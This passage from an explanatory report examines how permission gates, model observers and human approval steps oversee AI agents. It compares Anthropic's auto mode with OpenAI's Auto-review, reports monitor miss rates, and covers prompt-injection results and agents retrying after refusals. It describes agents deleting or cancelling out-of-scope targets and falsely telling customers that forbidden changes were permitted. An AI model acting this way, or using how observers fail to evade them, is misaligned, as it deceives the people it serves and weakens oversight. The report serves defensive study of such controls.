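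Sub-agents need extra checks because a sub-agent receives its parent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so the whole task looks authorized to an observer that sees only the sub-agent's conversation. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It then reviews the sub-agent's actions as it would the parent's. At the end, it checks the completed work and the report, in case the sub-agent read something that misled it. If this last check finds a problem, the parent still receives the report with a warning attached, but the warning can't reverse anything the sub-agent has already done.

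### Auto-review, step by step

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes how a second Codex agent answers the first agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox, in place of the user. The sandbox itself doesn't expand. The requests include running a command outside the sandbox, contacting a blocked network address and editing files outside the permitted folders. A call to a connected tool also needs review if the tool's labels or settings require approval.

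The reviewer considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect. Internally, OpenAI (2026) lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Under the policy, the reviewer must refuse actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security in broad or lasting ways, and causing serious irreversible damage. OpenAI also uses fixed rules alongside the reviewer. For example, its staff can let Codex view proposed code changes outside the sandbox without a review.

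Because the reviewer is an agent, it can look for missing information before deciding. If an agent asked to delete a folder, the reviewer could list the contents first. Its checks must be read-only, and OpenAI reports that it rarely runs them. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risks and what the user intended.

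If the reviewer receives many requests for ordinary actions, OpenAI advises adding narrow permissions to the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those requests. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the reviewer as recently as November 18, so some details may have changed since May.

### What the observer may read

Both companies hide the agent's private reasoning from the observer, but they differ on what else the observer can read. The table covers Auto-review as of May and the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends (Anthropic's servers now handle some reviews).

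| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | Relevant ones |
| Results of tool calls | No | Relevant ones, shortened if long |
| Further checks | Claude Code runs a few and supplies the results | The reviewer can run its own, if they only read |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by falsely claiming that the user approved the action earlier. Agents do make such false statements. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) examined 894 changes that four older commercial models made to records in simulated customer service. For 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change seem permitted. It did this for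 none of the 667 permitted changes.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. When it could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of overeager actions. When it could read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose user messages plus tool calls as a compromise.

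Removing tool results from the classifier's input keeps out instructions injected through files and web pages, but it also removes facts about the action's target. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job by its number, the remaining input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that number or invented it.

Anthropic has since used ordinary software to give the classifier some of the missing facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Owners can write software that attaches a note to a tool result, and the classifier reads the note but not the result. Notes should contain only facts from reliable records, because a note that copied a stranger's email into the classifier's input would bring back the risk of prompt injection.

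OpenAI's reviewer gets more of the evidence, but in limited space. *Add guardian approval MVP*, a change to Codex's open-source code, shortens long entries and marks the cuts, but a cut could remove a decisive line. The reviewer also sees the agent's reason for the request, which Cunningham kept as part of the proposed action in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*.

The results from Fayyazi and colleagues can also support OpenAI's choice. False justifications appeared only before forbidden changes, so they would be a useful warning sign to an observer that could check each claim against the records. Without access to the records, the observer might accept false claims, so showing it the agent's explanation is safer when it can also check the facts.

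### Reading the model's internal state

An observer can use the agent's internal state as well as its written output. The internal state is the list of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next as the model processes text. Fayyazi and colleagues tested whether this state can predict an unauthorized action before the model writes the tool call.

They built pairs of simulated tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determines whether an action is authorized. In one version the agent may grant someone access, for example, and in the other it may not. The researchers ran four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can inspect) on these tasks and recorded the state after the model finished its reasoning but before it wrote the call. From the recorded state $\phi$, they calculated a score,

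$$f(\phi) = w^{\top}\phi + b,$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ fitted to earlier runs. The gate flags an action if its score is above a threshold, which they set so that it flagged 10% of authorized critical actions in the development data. The fitting data included the same actions in their authorized versions, so the score couldn't succeed just by recognizing dangerous-looking actions.

On new tasks, a violation scored higher than an acceptable action about 94% of the time, but only 58% of the time when scored right after the model had read the decisive fact. Chance would give 50%. The threshold caught 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and flagged 7% to 14% of authorized critical actions.

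The full design, called "gate, then ask", steers the model at the first flag in a run. The software adds numbers to the model's internal state to push it away from violations, then has it write that turn again. At each later flag, the software asks an approver before the action runs. The repeated checks are necessary because steering a single turn often only delayed the violation. With Gemma-4, 70% of the violations that steering prevented at that turn happened later in the run.

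| Model | Runs with a violation, without and with the gate | Authorized work completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70%, 9% | 99.5%, 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41%, 7% | 95.5%, 95% |
| Muse | 35%, 20% | 100%, 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78%, 60% | 93%, 93.5% |

The starting rates are high because each run in the middle column resumed just before a point where the agent had previously broken the rule. In ordinary runs of the unauthorized tasks, the models broke the rule 2% to 13% of the time after reading the decisive fact. The approver was also a simulation that applied the correct rule, and no real office has such an approver. When the approver was instead a model that could pass unclear cases to a person, the calculated benefit remained, and a person would have had to answer 25% of the questions. This result comes from recorded requests, not live runs.

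At the moment of decision, reading the internal state was no more accurate overall than having another model read the agent's reasoning, but each check took less than a tenth of a second instead of 33 seconds. A firm could screen every action this way and send only the flagged ones to a slower observer.

The score seems to reflect whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized, so it stays low if an injected instruction, such as one in a stranger's email, convinces the agent that the owner wants the action. After the researchers recalibrated the score on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the gate reduced the success rate of injections on other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. The researchers didn't test models trained to hide their intentions from the gate. A firm that rents a closed model can't read the model's internal state, so it would need the developer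 to provide such a check.

### What happens after a refusal

After a refusal, both products let the agent try another approach. Claude Code now usually gives the agent the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation. OpenAI gives its agent, Codex, the reviewer's reasons and instructs it not to use a workaround to get the same result. Codex must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals.

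Continuing makes false blocks less costly, because the agent loses one attempt and not the whole task. But it also gives an unacceptable goal several chances to get through. If the observer misses each attempt with probability $m$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If an observer misses 20% of the actions it should catch, as the small firm's does, the chance that it misses at least one is 49% over three attempts and 99% over twenty. These figures assume that its errors are independent, which they probably aren't, since an observer that recognizes an action once is likely to recognize a similar one. Still, the calculation shows why a gate needs a limit on refusals.

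Claude Code pauses auto mode after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and goes back to prompting the user if the session is interactive. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the waiting action. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn.

Claude Code no longer ends unattended runs at its limit, so there is no firm bound on further attempts in such a run. The owner of an assistant that works at night should have the harness count refusals and end the run after too many.

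In Codex, the user can also select a refused action and approve one retry. The reviewer sees this approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of block. A timeout is different from a refusal, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action is unsafe.

### One refund through both designs

Suppose a customer emails the firm at 2 a.m. to say a lamp arrived cracked and ask for the $40 back. The assistant finds the order and proposes a refund to the original card. The amount is within the assistant's $50 limit, but the firm's automatic refund rule covers only late deliveries, so an observer has to decide.

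If the assistant runs on Claude Code, the owner must have turned on auto mode for unattended runs. No fixed rule settles the refund, so it goes to the classifier, which reads the wake-up prompt, the stored project instructions and the proposed call. The filter would probably flag the call, since it sends money out of the firm and no user has asked for it. The reasoning stage then checks for an exception or an explicit request. If the only relevant stored instruction is to "deal with complaints", that is too general, and the classifier should block the refund.

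The owner could add an exception for refunds of up to $50 on damaged goods. The classifier could then check the amount, but not the damage, because the customer's email is a tool result. It would have to rely on the assistant's reading of the email or block the refund. The firm's own software could attach a note confirming that the order belongs to the sender, that the lamp cost $40 and that nobody has refunded it. Those facts would rule out several mistakes, but they wouldn't prove that the lamp was cracked.

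With Codex, the refund might not reach a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, also as of May, scheduled runs use an approval setting called "never" wherever company policy allows it. Under that setting, Auto-review has nothing to review, and only the sandbox and fixed rules limit the assistant. For the refund to reach Auto-review, an administrator must forbid the setting, and the refund tool must require approval, either through its labels or because the owner has set it that way.

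If both conditions hold, the reviewer gets the wake-up prompt, the assistant's messages, the email, the order record and the proposed refund with the assistant's reason. It can compare the complaint with the order, and may well approve such a small payment to the original card. If the email falsely said that the owner had approved a larger sum, the reviewer would have to recognize that the sender has no authority to approve anything.

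### Judging without a user's request

Both products judge an action partly by what the user asked for, but at 2 a.m. nobody at the firm has asked for anything. An observer may mistake the heartbeat prompt for a request from the owner and approve too much, or it may recognize that the prompt isn't a request, find no specific authorization, and block useful work.

The owner can supply the missing authorization by writing the standing grant into the observer's policy, including the permitted actions, amounts and recipients. The assistant must not be able to edit that policy. The harness should also indicate to the observer that a timer started the run, so that it compares the refund with the standing grant instead of searching the prompt for consent that nobody gave.

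## How often model observers get it wrong

Published miss rates range from 0.7% to 93% for OpenAI's Auto-review, and from 5.7% to 81% for Anthropic's auto mode. Most of that spread comes from the tests, which differ in what counts as an unacceptable action, who decided that, and whether the observer could have known the rule.

### The developers' own figures

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions for its launch in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' everyday work. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

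| | False blocks, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the filter's false blocks. It also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, so misses rise about 2.5-fold on the real actions and threefold on the synthetic ones. That trade is sensible for a programmer whose agent makes hundreds of calls per request. The small firm's assistant takes only about 30 outward actions a day, so the filter alone would hold two or three acceptable ones for an employee. A firm building its own observer might accept those delays in return for fewer misses, though rates measured on code may not apply to office work.

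Fifty-two actions is a small sample. If the 17% stands for 9 misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The false-block rate is far more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The sample also includes only oversteps that somebody noticed, and the classifier may more often miss those that looked routine to everyone.

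In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

OpenAI also measured usability and safety on different data. For usability, Trębacz and colleagues ran Auto-review on real, user-approved requests to go beyond the sandbox, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% isn't quite a false-block rate, because users sometimes approve requests that should be refused.

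Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic actions because real traffic contained too few dangerous ones for a safety test. It caught 90.3% of the overeager cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Across all prompt-injection categories, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, it caught 90.2%. They explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The miss rate for prompt injection therefore ranges from 0.7% to 9.8%, depending on how serious an action must be to count.

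### Outside tests and real sessions

For a later test, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its environment, and Apollo tested it again. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the classifier now caught about half of those it had missed the first time, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across these and the attacks Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

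Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than Claude's unprompted behavior. But malicious actions aren't necessarily harder to catch. In the March tests, synthetic leaks got through less often than real overeager actions. In a comparison with human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whole products against prompt injection, with 72 scenarios run 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. These figures combine the agent's own resistance with the observer's. With the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, which left almost none for auto mode to stop. Without checks, 19.03% succeeded against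 GPT-5.6 Sol, so Codex's protections stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. These figures rely on a model's grading of harm. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

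### AmPermBench

Many requests have a clear goal but unclear limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on such requests with a benchmark called AmPermBench. The benchmark covers four routine tasks: canceling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old files from cloud storage and deleting old code branches. Each task has 32 versions, for 128 requests in total. The wording varies from a direct command to a hint, the target from one named item to a broad selection, and the setting from low to high stakes.

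A fixed policy lists the targets that each request authorizes. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's own job but not a colleague's similarly named one. Ji and colleagues ran the requests through Claude Code in isolated containers with simulated tools, and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labeled each action by comparing it with the policy. A person rechecked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

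| Actions | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 exempt file edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The simulated systems kept their records in the project folder, where auto mode lets agents edit files without review. Many real systems don't work this way, though Ji and colleagues point out that some do. The 160 reviewed actions are the better measure of the classifier's judgment. Among these, it stopped 30% of the unacceptable actions and 32% of the acceptable ones.

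Random blocking would have done about as well. Suppose an observer blocks every action with the same probability $q$, whether or not the action is acceptable. Its miss rate $m$ and false-block rate $f$ are then

$$m = 1-q, \quad f = q, \quad\text{so}\quad m+f = 1.$$

If an observer can tell actions it should block from actions it should allow, its false-block rate and miss rate add up to less than 1. For a perfect observer, they add up to 0. For the 160 reviewed actions, the sum is 1.02. Auto mode blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it didn't get better at telling which ones to block. Over all 253 actions, its false-block rate rose from 9.2% in low-stakes settings to 34.8% in high-stakes ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

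The gate therefore achieved little on these tasks. The agent completed 29.7% of them safely without it and 32.8% with it.

Ji and colleagues call AmPermBench a stress test and see no contradiction with Anthropic's 17%, since they deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets close together. But the broadest requests are more than ambiguous, because they drop the word "my" and mention only "the stale jobs". The policy still authorizes only the user's own jobs, and an observer can't learn that restriction from the request.

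### Rules that nobody had stated

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, examined how many errors come from such unstated rules. They ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba. On the AmPermBench tasks, the observers performed as follows:

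| Product | Miss rate | False-block rate | Sum $m+f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 0.91 |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 1.03 |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 1.11 |

None of the three observers blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly different rate from authorized ones. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each observer judged its own agent's actions. The prompt-injection cases produced no out-of-scope actions, so they could only be used to measure false-block rates, which were about 12%, 0.7% and 13%.

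Yang and colleagues then checked what an observer would have needed to know to stop each of the 143 out-of-scope actions. In 132 cases, the action broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete stale files from a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the observer approved. The benchmark counts this as a miss because its answer key limits the deletion to the user's own files.

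A model observer cannot infer a rule that is missing from its input, however much it reasons. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, shows this with pairs of tasks that have identical text but opposite correct answers. An observer that blocks with probability $q$ judges both tasks correctly with probability $q(1-q)$, which is at most one in four. It can do better only by looking up facts outside the text.

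### Why a stronger model didn't reliably help

Yang and colleagues sent the recorded review requests, unchanged and so still lacking the rule, to a stronger model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 with the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on 224 authorized actions from the prompt-injection cases also rose from 23 to 134, so a firm that tracked only its miss rate would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

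In another comparison, nine models judged the same 227 actions using a common procedure modeled on Qwen Code's observer. They missed between 29% and 87% of the out-of-scope actions. The setting that best separated these from authorized actions still missed 29% of them and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

More information about the targets didn't help much either. The pooled miss rate was 58% with the request and tool calls alone, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% when the targets' current owner and status were also included. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is a reason to block its deletion only if a rule protects colleagues' files.

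An observer's verdicts also vary from one pass to the next. Claude Code's usual observer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three passes. A single pass over so few actions gives only a rough estimate of the observer's miss rate.

### What a written scope changed

Next, Yang and colleagues added one statement of scope to each request and had the observers judge the same recorded actions again. One statement, for example, permitted deleting only files in the development area that belonged to the user Alex and to the login component, without listing the files that met those conditions.

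| Product | Miss rate without and with the statement | False-block rate without and with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

The statement reduced both misses and false blocks, although for Codex the drop in false blocks could be chance. Making an observer stricter, by contrast, reduces misses but increases false blocks. Qwen Code's rates of 20% and 2% happen to match those of the small firm's hypothetical observer.

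In the common procedure, adding the statement cut misses from 58% to 9% and false blocks from 25% to 9%. Adding tool outputs, which hadn't helped before, then cut misses to 2%, and adding the targets' current details cut them to 1%. Tool outputs helped with canceling computing jobs, for example, because the cancel command contains only the job's number. Even when given the rule, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, but they missed 4% once they could read the earlier output that named each job's owner. The observers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read tool outputs, and six of their nine remaining misses were cancellations of this kind.

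Codex's remaining misses have another cause. Its reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and, separately, how risky the action is, and a lower risk rating can outweigh missing permission. In one run with the scope statements, the reviewer rated authorization as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was reversible or small.

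The statements changed the agents' behavior even more than the observers'. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on the three products with the statements included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. This agrees with the earlier paired test, in which Claude Code stopped overstepping once the prompt stated its scope.

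Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. The 8% to 26% is therefore the rate at which observers fail to apply a fully stated rule. An owner's instructions will have gaps and errors, and the study didn't test statements with such flaws or attackers who adapt to the observer.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, found a similar effect on different data. Beno's company, Agent Approve, is developing a gate of this kind. Beno tested 23 models, most of them decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. Beno first gave the models one-sentence rules about actions such as permanently deleting data, then added examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. With the examples, the models caught 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points more of the hazards in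 a set of 1,108 synthetic tool calls, and 21 of the 23 also raised fewer false alarms.

One model, Jev 1.14, cut the share of hazards it missed from 10.7% to 1.8% and the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. The starting interruption rate was high because the model checked 23 rules for every action, and each rule gave a false alarm about 2.5% of the time. A firm that keeps adding vague rules to its observer can expect the same problem. Three strong models kept nearly all of their improvement when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary prose, so the added information seems to matter more than its format. However, the examples and the labels came from the same rulebook, so this test too measures how well models apply boundaries that are already settled.

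### When the permission is in the input

AuthorizationPairs includes from the start the rule that AmPermBench omits and that Yang and colleagues added back. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios for this benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each scenario puts one operation in four contexts, two where it is lawful and two where it is forbidden. A refund, for example, may be lawful while an employee's authority to issue it is active and forbidden after the firm revokes that authority. An observer that has learned only that refunds are risky gets half the cases wrong.

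Three security experts labeled the 200 contexts independently and all agreed on 186. Two of the eight observers matched the labels on all 160 contexts used for testing: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reasoned before answering, and Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies written policies. Three others allowed 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72. This isn't surprising, since an unauthorized refund contains no offensive wording.

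A model that catches all 80 forbidden operations in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 4%. A larger test used 1,215 access requests, labeled by the software that enforces access policies. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and failed to approve 10 of the 767 permitted ones. When Jing and colleagues also required Safeguard's approval, Safeguard rejected the wrongly approved request, but it also rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

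Some blocks in this study occurred because the model gave no usable verdict, as with the refusals by Claude Opus 5.5. In one test, a smaller model had to explain its decision in a set format. None of the 80 forbidden operations got through, but the software blocked 58 of them because it couldn't read the model's reply. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead. When the software forced valid formatting, 71 did, and still no forbidden operation got through. A firm should therefore log blocks based on a verdict separately from blocks caused by the lack of one.

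### Reconciling the figures

The tests disagree partly because they count different actions as unacceptable. OpenAI's policy lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions, so approving a small, reversible overstep can be correct under that policy but a miss in AmPermBench, which gives no weight to severity. Three of the out-of-scope actions in the study by Yang and colleagues changed nothing, including two attempts to restart services that didn't exist. By contrast, someone had refused or reported each of Anthropic's 52 actions.

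The labels are also open to dispute. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people who hadn't seen the benchmark's labels judged whether 106 changes proposed by agents were authorized. They reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times and accepted a change that the benchmark prohibited six times. Some of the misses in such benchmarks are probably actions that many users would have allowed.

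Yang and colleagues kept the actions, labels and observers the same and changed only the request, so neither difference can explain their results. Most of the gap between their high and low figures comes from whether the observer could know the rule. This may also help explain why Anthropic's 17% lies in between. Real requests often contain some evidence of permission, and the classifier typically erred by treating that evidence as stronger than it was.

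A single miss rate for "auto mode" or "Auto-review" is therefore of little use to a firm. Tests on code and servers suggest a miss rate between 1% and 26% when the rule is written down and the observer has the relevant facts, but the observer is likely to do little better than chance if the rule is unwritten.

### Runs that no user started

A heartbeat prompt is vaguer than most AmPermBench requests, so the observer depends on how precisely the standing grant states its limits.

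The grant should therefore state its scope the way the statements in the study by Yang and colleagues do. A statement for refunds might say, "Refund only orders placed by the sender of the email, up to $50, to the card used for the purchase." This statement belongs in both the assistant's instructions and the observer's policy, since a stated scope improved the behavior of both. The study also supports giving the observer facts from the firm's records, since details about the target reduced misses once the rule was explicit.

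Another test supports telling the observer what started a run and which part of the grant applies. *Same Action, Different Justification* tested model judges on pairs of identical actions that differed only in how permission had reached the agent. Judges given only the tool, target and parameters scored near zero when the difference lay in the delegated scope. Under the test's assumptions, a gate with trusted records of each action's origin and scope could separate all the pairs.

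The gate should block or hold any action outside the grant, even a small and reversible one. Codex's reviewer doesn't guarantee this. A fixed rule can guarantee it when the limits are as precise as those in the refund sentence, so the model observer only has to judge what ordinary software can't check.

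## Asking a person for approval

When a rule or a model observer holds one of the assistant's actions, the employee who reviews it may not see it until hours later, and won't have watched the assistant read the email, look up the order or choose the amount. The approval is meaningful only if the request contains everything relevant to the decision and the harness carries out exactly what the request described.

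### Approving an exact intent

A request such as "Resolve the complaint about the lamp?" asks for approval of a goal. An employee who says yes leaves the amount, the recipient and the wording to the assistant. The UT Austin lecture has the agent work these out first and put them in an intent, which is a complete description of one effect. The intent also lists preconditions, the facts that must still be true when the action runs. For the cracked lamp, it might look like this:

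| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Refund |
| Order | 1182, one table lamp |
| Amount | $40.00 |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order |
| Timing | Immediately after approval |
| Preconditions | The order belongs to the sender, and nobody has refunded the lamp |

Preparing an intent changes nothing outside the assistant's workspace, so the assistant can do it at 2 a.m. Ordinary software then checks that the fields are complete, the order exists and the firm's rules allow the assistant to propose such a refund, and the employee sees only the requests that pass.

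### Tying the approval to the intent

A digest is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing $40.00 to $48.00 gives a different one. When the employee approves the intent, the software stores its digest with the approval. Before the refund runs, the gate calculates the digest of the refund the assistant now wants to make and compares the two. (The software has to write every intent in one standard form first, because "$40" and "$40.00" are different texts.)

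The digest alone wouldn't stop the assistant from making the same refund twice, so the approval also carries a single-use code, a long random number that the gate crosses off on first use.

In the lecture's design, an approval also expires 15 minutes after the person gives it. A request can wait all weekend for an answer, but a "yes" at 9:00 can't be used after 9:15. Since the firm's assistant runs only every 30 minutes, the approval itself should trigger a run.

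Let $I$ be the approved intent, $I'$ the one that the assistant submits, $H$ the digest function, $n$ the single-use code, $t$ the current time and $t_{\text{exp}}$ the expiry time. The gate executes the action only if

$$t < t_{\text{exp}}, \quad H(I') = H(I), \quad n \notin \text{Used},$$

and every precondition still holds. The gate should mark the code as used before it sends the refund. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, follow this order in a system called EffectMatch, so a crash can't make a used approval valid again. After a crash, the firm may not know whether the refund went through, and an employee has to find out before approving another.

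European bank customers already give approvals of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment providers to show a person authorizing an online payment the amount and the payee. The resulting code works once, and any change to the amount or the payee invalidates it. The regulation doesn't cover a firm's internal approvals, but they raise the same problem of tying an approval to a specific action.

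### A refund that changes after approval

Suppose an employee approves the $40 refund at 9:00 on Monday, and the approval starts a run. Meanwhile, the customer has written again to say the bulb was also broken and to ask for $48. The assistant changes the amount and submits the refund with the approval it already has.

The gate refuses this refund because the digest of the $48 intent doesn't match the stored one, even though the amount is under the $50 limit and the approval is only two minutes old and unused. The payment service never receives the request. The assistant can prepare a new intent for $48, which the employee can approve or refuse.

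Other changes fail at other checks:

| What happens after the 9:00 approval | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The assistant submits $48 instead of $40 | Digest |
| A colleague refunds the $40 over the phone at 9:05 | Precondition |
| The assistant submits the refund again after it has gone through | Single-use code |
| A slow run submits the refund at 9:20 | Expiry |

In the phone example, the situation changes but the intent doesn't, so the digest still matches. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone approves marking an invoice as paid and the vendor is then added to a blocklist. EffectMatch ties the approval to the state of the task, so this change voids the approval. On 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect change that the researchers tested.

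The recheck should come as late as possible. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a browser tool that records the recipient and amount when a person approves an action, then compares them with the request as it leaves the browser. If either has changed, no matter when or how, the tool aborts the action and asks the person again.

### What a digest leaves out

A digest covers only the text it was calculated from. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) points out that an approved file can stay the same while other files it refers to change. If an employee approves an email template that inserts prices from a list on the shared drive, the template's digest will still match after somebody edits the list. The intent should therefore also include a digest of the price list, or the finished email.

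Scripts make this harder because they can load many files. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of June 2026, describes a partial solution for commands on some connected machines. The software stores the command and its folder when it asks for approval, runs that stored version, and rejects later edits. For a script, it also tries to tie the approval to one file, and it denies the run if that file changes. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to create the approval. OpenClaw calls this protection best-effort. A fixed "refund" operation whose inputs fit in a short table is much easier to approve reliably than a script.

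Developers can't assume that a ready-made approval step has these properties. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten frameworks for building agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the action that ran was the one approved. Three passed, one passed in part, and four failed. Five mechanisms tracked used approvals only within the run, so under some conditions the same approval could count twice. The firm should keep its list of used codes outside the run.

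### What the approver reads

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. The first condition rules out approval by email at the firm, since strangers can write to the shared inbox and the assistant can send from it. Employees should instead log in to an approval page that the assistant can't open or edit.

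If the assistant writes the approval request, the employee approves the assistant's description of the refund, which may be wrong. Kodathala and colleagues have separate software build the request from the intended action, with the agent's explanation in a section marked as untrusted. They tested this with 15 language models as approvers, so the results don't show how people would do. The models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%, but they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. Using a second device for the approval added no measurable benefit, so a small firm may not need one.

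*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends showing the agent's reasoning along with the action, its likely impact and the history of the run. The two recommendations are compatible if the request labels each claim with its source. The employee can then read that the order cost $40, according to the records, and that the lamp arrived cracked, according to the customer.

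### Consent and veto

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides what to do and whether to tell the human. The two levels in the middle matter most for a gate:

- **Level 5, consent.** The computer chooses an action and carries it out only if the human approves.
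- **Level 6, veto.** The computer chooses an action, tells the human in time to stop it, and otherwise goes ahead.

At level 7, the computer acts first and then tells the human, as in the firm's rule for moving appointments.

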